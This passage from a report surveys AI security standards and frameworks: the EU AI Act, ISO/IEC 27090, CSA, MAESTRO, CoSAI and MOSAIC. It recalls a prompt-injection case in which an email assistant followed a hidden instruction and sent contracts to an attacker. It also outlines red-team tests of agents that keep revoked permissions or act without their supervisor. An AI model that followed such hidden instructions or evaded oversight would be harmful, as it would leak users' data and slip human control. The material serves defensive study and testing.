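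The cybersecurity standard doesn't cover misinformation because Article 15(5) is about attacks by third parties, and a model can be wrong without being attacked. Other paragraphs of Article 15 deal with accuracy, so the company still has a legal duty here.

Conversely, the Act requires protection against evasion, but the LLM Top 10 leaves out altered pictures that mislead image classifiers. A company that makes high-risk image recognition software and checks it only against the LLM list would miss one of the five classes. The AI Exchange covers all five.

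OWASP's Crosswalk also has a file for the AI Act, which can help a company find the relevant parts of the law.

### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, published the international standard on October 14, 2026. *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026) is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI, and is meant to help them understand, detect and mitigate threats throughout an AI system's life.

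OWASP contributed to ISO/IEC 27090 partly through Europe, because Working Group 5 also acts as the link to ISO for this standard. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary from a company that runs a site on ISO's security standards, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. OWASP's 70 pages would need heavy cutting to fit into that part of the standard, although some of the material could have gone into the clause on mitigations or the annexes.

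ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so organisations can't get certified against it, though they can against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Following ISO/IEC 27090 also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In practice it is closer to the AI Exchange than to the planned European standard because it offers advice, but it has more formal standing than the Exchange.

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. ISO and IEC deliberately limited it to security threats specific to AI. Still, a company that used only this standard would miss failures with no attacker, including much of what OWASP lists under Misinformation.

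### Where the European standard stands

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on May 7, 2026 and closed in July. National bodies set their own deadlines for public comments. DIN's, for example, was July 15. Neither CEN-CENELEC nor the national bodies appear to have published the result. On October 21, the European Parliament's researchers still listed the standard as in development.

If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and publish the standard, leaving the comments for the next version. This is one of the exceptional measures their technical boards adopted in October 2025 to speed up the AI Act standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Skipping the vote saves months, but known problems can remain in the first edition. For instance, if national experts objected in July that the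 generative AI clause was too thin, companies might still have to work with it until a revision.

The boards also asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The announcement doesn't name the six, so it is unclear whether the cybersecurity standard was one of them.

CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18282 on January 12, 2027, which would miss the boards' target of late 2026. The date is plausible, judging by EN 18286 on quality management, the first standard to take this route. The enquiry for EN 18286 was due to start shortly after the October 2025 decision, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12, 2026. A similar interval of eight or nine months would put the cybersecurity standard in early 2027.

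Even after publication, the standard wouldn't create a presumption of conformity until the Commission had assessed and cited it. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC expected the citation of EN 18286 some months after approval. If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January and the Commission takes about as long, companies with Annex III systems would have perhaps half a year to apply it before December 2027.

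### Criticism of the process

The main public criticism concerns who writes the AI Act standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21 as a whole. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see who the experts work for or read the minutes. Because the standards have legal effects, the group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

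The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. It cited other safeguards, saying that seven of its officials observe the committee and that it reviews each standard before citing it. When the group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them. CEN and CENELEC say the committee has the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including small businesses and civil society groups.

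The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely accepted the Commission's defence. In her decision of November 25, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. But she also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness.

The complaint wasn't about OWASP, and van der Veer's employer, the Software Improvement Group, is public knowledge. But the lack of public minutes also makes OWASP's claims hard to check. An outsider with access to Working Group 5's records could compare the 70 pages OWASP submitted with the text the group accepted.

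## How does OWASP work with the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI?

OWASP has written a guide with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and joined a steering committee at the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). In April 2026, it brought both organisations together with NIST and others in a coordination group called MOSAIC. These partnerships have less force than text in an official standard. No company has to follow a joint guide, and a committee seat doesn't oblige either organisation to adopt the other's documents.

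### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of measures for securing AI systems. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). It includes CSA's older matrix for cloud services, so it also covers general security topics such as data centres and encryption keys. The Model Security domain adds 13 controls against threats such as poisoned models and stolen model weights.

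An OWASP entry starts from a risk rather than, like a control in CSA's matrix, from a measure an organisation should have in place. CSA also assigns controls to roles, such as the model supplier or the company building an application on the model. A company can assess itself with a 320-question questionnaire and submit the result to CSA's STAR Registry, or have an outside auditor certify it.

CSA maps the matrix to five outside frameworks, but none of them is an OWASP list. The April version of OWASP's Crosswalk had no file for the matrix either. Despite the partnership, a company that wanted to match an OWASP entry to a CSA control had to do it itself.

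CSA reports that the EU AI Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 controls, about 20%, and that the ISO standard for AI management covers 145, or 59%. These percentages show how much of the matrix each document covers, but not how much of the AI Act the matrix covers, so a company could apply all 247 controls and still miss a legal duty under the Act.

### MAESTRO

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a particular system. In February 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed a method for AI agents called MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Ken Huang, a Cloud Security Alliance fellow, argued that older methods such as Microsoft's STRIDE were useful for common software threats but didn't deal well with agents that make their own decisions and interact with each other.

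MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats in each:

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The AI models that the agents use | A crafted input fools the model |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases and document stores | An attacker poisons the data |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
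| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The servers or cloud service | An attacker hijacks computing power |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs expose confidential data |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Protection across all the other layers | An attacker takes over a security agent |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The applications where agents meet users and other agents | An attacker changes an agent's goal |

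The analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers, such as poisoned data in layer 2 that leads an agent to misuse a tool in layer 7. MAESTRO's *Overview*, a playbook derived from OWASP's guide to the method, says this analysis is probably excessive for a single model call with no tools, memory or autonomy.

### The joint guides

OWASP's GenAI Security Project adopted MAESTRO within three months. The project already had a taxonomy of agent threats, which OWASP (2025) says Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to or build into their products. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that taxonomy to systems of several agents. The taxonomy fits well with MAESTRO because it describes the threats, and analysts can use MAESTRO's layers to organise their search for them. The guide also applies the method to case studies.

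The AI Exchange also helped produce a second guide, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which was released on May 28 and explains how to red-team AI agents. Huang (2025) says in the background section that the guide began as internal research at Huang's company, DistributedApps.ai. A CSA working group and the AI Exchange then adopted it, and people from both joined as contributors and reviewers.

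The guide has twelve categories of tests. In one, testers try to make an agent keep permissions it should have lost. In another, they check whether the agent can carry on without the person who is supposed to supervise it. Others deal with poisoned memory, attacks that spread between agents, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. The guide doesn't cover how to fix the problems testers find, and it refers readers to a separate OWASP guide for tests of the model alone.

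Much of the connection between the organisations is through one person, as it was in OWASP's early work in Europe. In this case it is Huang, who created MAESTRO and was lead author of the red teaming guide.

The partners continued this work in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which examines whether PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool, could automate the tests. PyRIT can hold long hostile conversations with a model and score its answers, but it doesn't run real agents or enforce their permissions. For example, a tester can tell the model that its temporary administrator role has ended and then ask for a restricted file. A refusal is a good sign, but because the role existed only in the conversation, the test doesn't show whether the company's real access system would have blocked the request.

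### From an OWASP entry to a CSA control

In the earlier example, an email assistant followed a hidden instruction and sent contracts to an attacker. This attack falls under ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack in the Agentic Top 10. The closest threat in MAESTRO is Agent Goal Manipulation, in layer 7. Of the AI Controls Matrix controls that Bregkou names, the closest is AIS-15, which deals with prompt injection.

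This chain is unofficial, and other people might choose different links. The assistant pursued the wrong goal at layer 7, but the attack got in because the software didn't handle an untrusted email safely, and Huang lists attacks on input handling under layer 3. OWASP deals with this sensibly in the Crosswalk by separately recording, for each of the 50 incidents, the layers where the attack started, spread, did harm and escaped detection.

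AIS-15 deals only with the injection, so the company would still need another control for the assistant's permissions.

### Two mappings to AIUC-1

Like OWASP, CSA has mapped its work to AIUC-1, the private certification standard for AI agents. CSA found no counterpart in AIUC-1 for 104 of its own 247 controls. Of these, 97 concern matters such as building security and staff, which AIUC-1 leaves by design to general security standards. CSA considers the other seven to be real gaps specific to AI. They include AIS-15 and a bill of materials, which lists the components in a service.

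OWASP also found that AIUC-1 may need stronger supply chain requirements, particularly for proving where components come from. CSA and OWASP started from different lists, so their agreement makes this finding more convincing. They appear to differ on prompt injection, where CSA sees no equivalent of AIS-15 but OWASP links AIUC-1 controls to goal hijacking. Both can be right, because a standard can reduce a risk without requiring the specific measure CSA has in mind.

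### The Coalition for Secure AI

Technology companies launched CoSAI, a project of the open standards consortium OASIS Open, at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024. Sponsors fund it, and an unofficial profile, *CoSAI*, lists Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and PayPal among its top-level sponsors. People from Google and Cisco chair its governing board, and people from IBM and Anthropic chair its Technical Steering Committee. CoSAI says any developer can take part in the technical work for free.

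Four workstreams divide that work:

- Workstream 1 deals with the supply chain, including where models come from and whether anyone has tampered with them.
- Workstream 2 helps security teams decide what to invest in as attackers and their own companies use more AI.
- Workstream 3 covers risk governance, including checklists and the question of who is responsible for what.
- Workstream 4 develops secure designs for agents.

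The Risk Map is the part of CoSAI's work most closely tied to OWASP's lists. It began at Google, which donated the data in September 2025 (OASIS Open, 2025). The map connects risks to controls and to the people responsible, either those who create a model or those who use it. CoSAI maps it to MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, STRIDE and the LLM Top 10, but not to the Agentic Top 10.

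*Metadata Mappings*, the unofficial copy of CoSAI's notes that contains the NIST code errors, also describes the mapping method. The mappers read each framework and CoSAI's own descriptions, matched them by attack technique and type of harm, and checked the matches against published research. *Metadata Mappings* calls the result a "best-effort initial population". That is a fair way to start, but the description doesn't mention a review by OWASP or MITRE.

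OWASP is now in a better position to suggest corrections. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) welcomed OWASP, CSA and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, to its Technical Steering Committee. The three groups take part in discussions about what CoSAI should work on next, which should help the organisations share good practice and avoid contradicting each other. CoSAI doesn't say that the seat gives OWASP a veto or makes CoSAI's papers OWASP documents.

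The organisations still publish on the same subjects. In January 2026 CoSAI released a paper on the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools. According to another unofficial profile, *OWASP*, the foundation followed on February 16 with a guide to developing secure MCP servers, the programs that offer those tools. OWASP also has an MCP Top 10, and CoSAI plans a second version of its paper. Some overlap is useful, since developers need building instructions and security chiefs need an overview of the threats. But someone who wants to secure an MCP server now has several documents to compare.

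### MOSAIC

On April 21, 2026, the AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, held an invitation-only forum in Arlington, near Washington. The participants formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists eight founding members: CSA, CoSAI, NIST, SANS, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and two OWASP projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project.

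MOSAIC reports that the participating organizations agreed to stay fully independent, avoid creating more committees, and coordinate through GitHub, a site for shared software projects. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists next steps that include common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk", and a way to share plans.

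MITRE isn't among MOSAIC's founders, although OWASP and CoSAI both map their work to MITRE ATLAS. ISO and CEN-CENELEC, which publish the official standards, are also absent. According to MOSAIC's *News & announcements*, the group intended to align with the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The forum was by invitation, so an organisation's absence doesn't mean it refused to join.

The founders' commitment was also looser than the announcements suggest. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set August 1, 2026 as the target for a charter, which the member organisations would approve "in addition to the personal commitments already made". Individuals had made commitments, but their organisations still had to agree on the rules. It is unclear whether the organisations met the August date.

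MOSAIC had produced little by June 2026. It had a website, a roadmap and a public repository, but the repository's front page, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, showed no releases. Work had begun on shared definitions, a standard form for describing each initiative, and a first common topic (the identity of AI agents), with NIST leading the discussions.

### Linking standards through OpenCRE

The AI Exchange also presented a more technical answer to the problem at the forum, a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE (Common Requirement Enumeration), an open-source platform that links security standards. OpenCRE connects documents through links from their items to a common set of requirements. In April the AI taxonomy was in beta, and the AI Exchange showed its links beside individual threats and controls.

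This saves a lot of work. Mapping ten documents directly to each other takes 45 mappings, one for each pair, while linking each document to a central hub takes ten links. An eleventh document would need ten more direct mappings but only one more link to the hub. With the hub, when OWASP renumbers the LLM Top 10, someone has to update one set of links instead of a separate mapping for every other document.

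However, indirect links can be less exact than direct mappings. For example, prompt injection and NIST's Measure 2.7 could both link to a general requirement to test a system against attacks. OpenCRE would then connect them, even though meeting Measure 2.7 doesn't remove the risk of prompt injection. A direct mapping can include a note explaining that difference. A mistake in the hub also affects every document that uses the same requirement.

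### Does AI security need another coordinating body?

In making the case for MOSAIC, Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, said that security staff had complained for two years that conflicting guidance was slowing them down, and that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers. SANS Institute supports this with a survey in which 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to that lack of skills. But these figures are about skills, which a team can lack even when all the guidance agrees.

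The word "control" is a better example, because it has a narrower meaning in the draft European standard than in OWASP's documents. A shared glossary would help and would take little work.

*MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026), a message to OWASP's board from the AI Exchange's founder, describes the worst case for MOSAIC as a map of initiatives in a standard format, plus some terms to align, with only a few members. The best case is a busy platform where many organisations reach "one voice". Even the worst case would be useful to someone choosing between frameworks.

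OWASP and CSA already coordinate by writing guides together, and both now sit on CoSAI's committee, which is also supposed to align their work. But MOSAIC can't make an independent member change a definition or withdraw a duplicate guide. Better coordination also wouldn't remove every difference, because a catalogue of attacks and a risk management process have different uses.

OWASP also has its own interest in the project. In the same message, van der Veer asked for fast approval of the repository so that no other organisation would start one first, and called this OWASP's "window of opportunity". Because OWASP competes for attention with some of the members, it may find it harder to persuade them that it is a neutral host, although open membership and a public repository should help.

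Agent identity will be a good test of whether MOSAIC is useful. CoSAI published a paper on it in April, OWASP has a Top 10 for the accounts and keys that software uses, and OWASP's AIUC-1 mapping lists agent identity as a gap. MOSAIC will save readers some work if its members settle on common terms and revise their existing documents to match, but if they only publish another paper, readers will have one more document to read.
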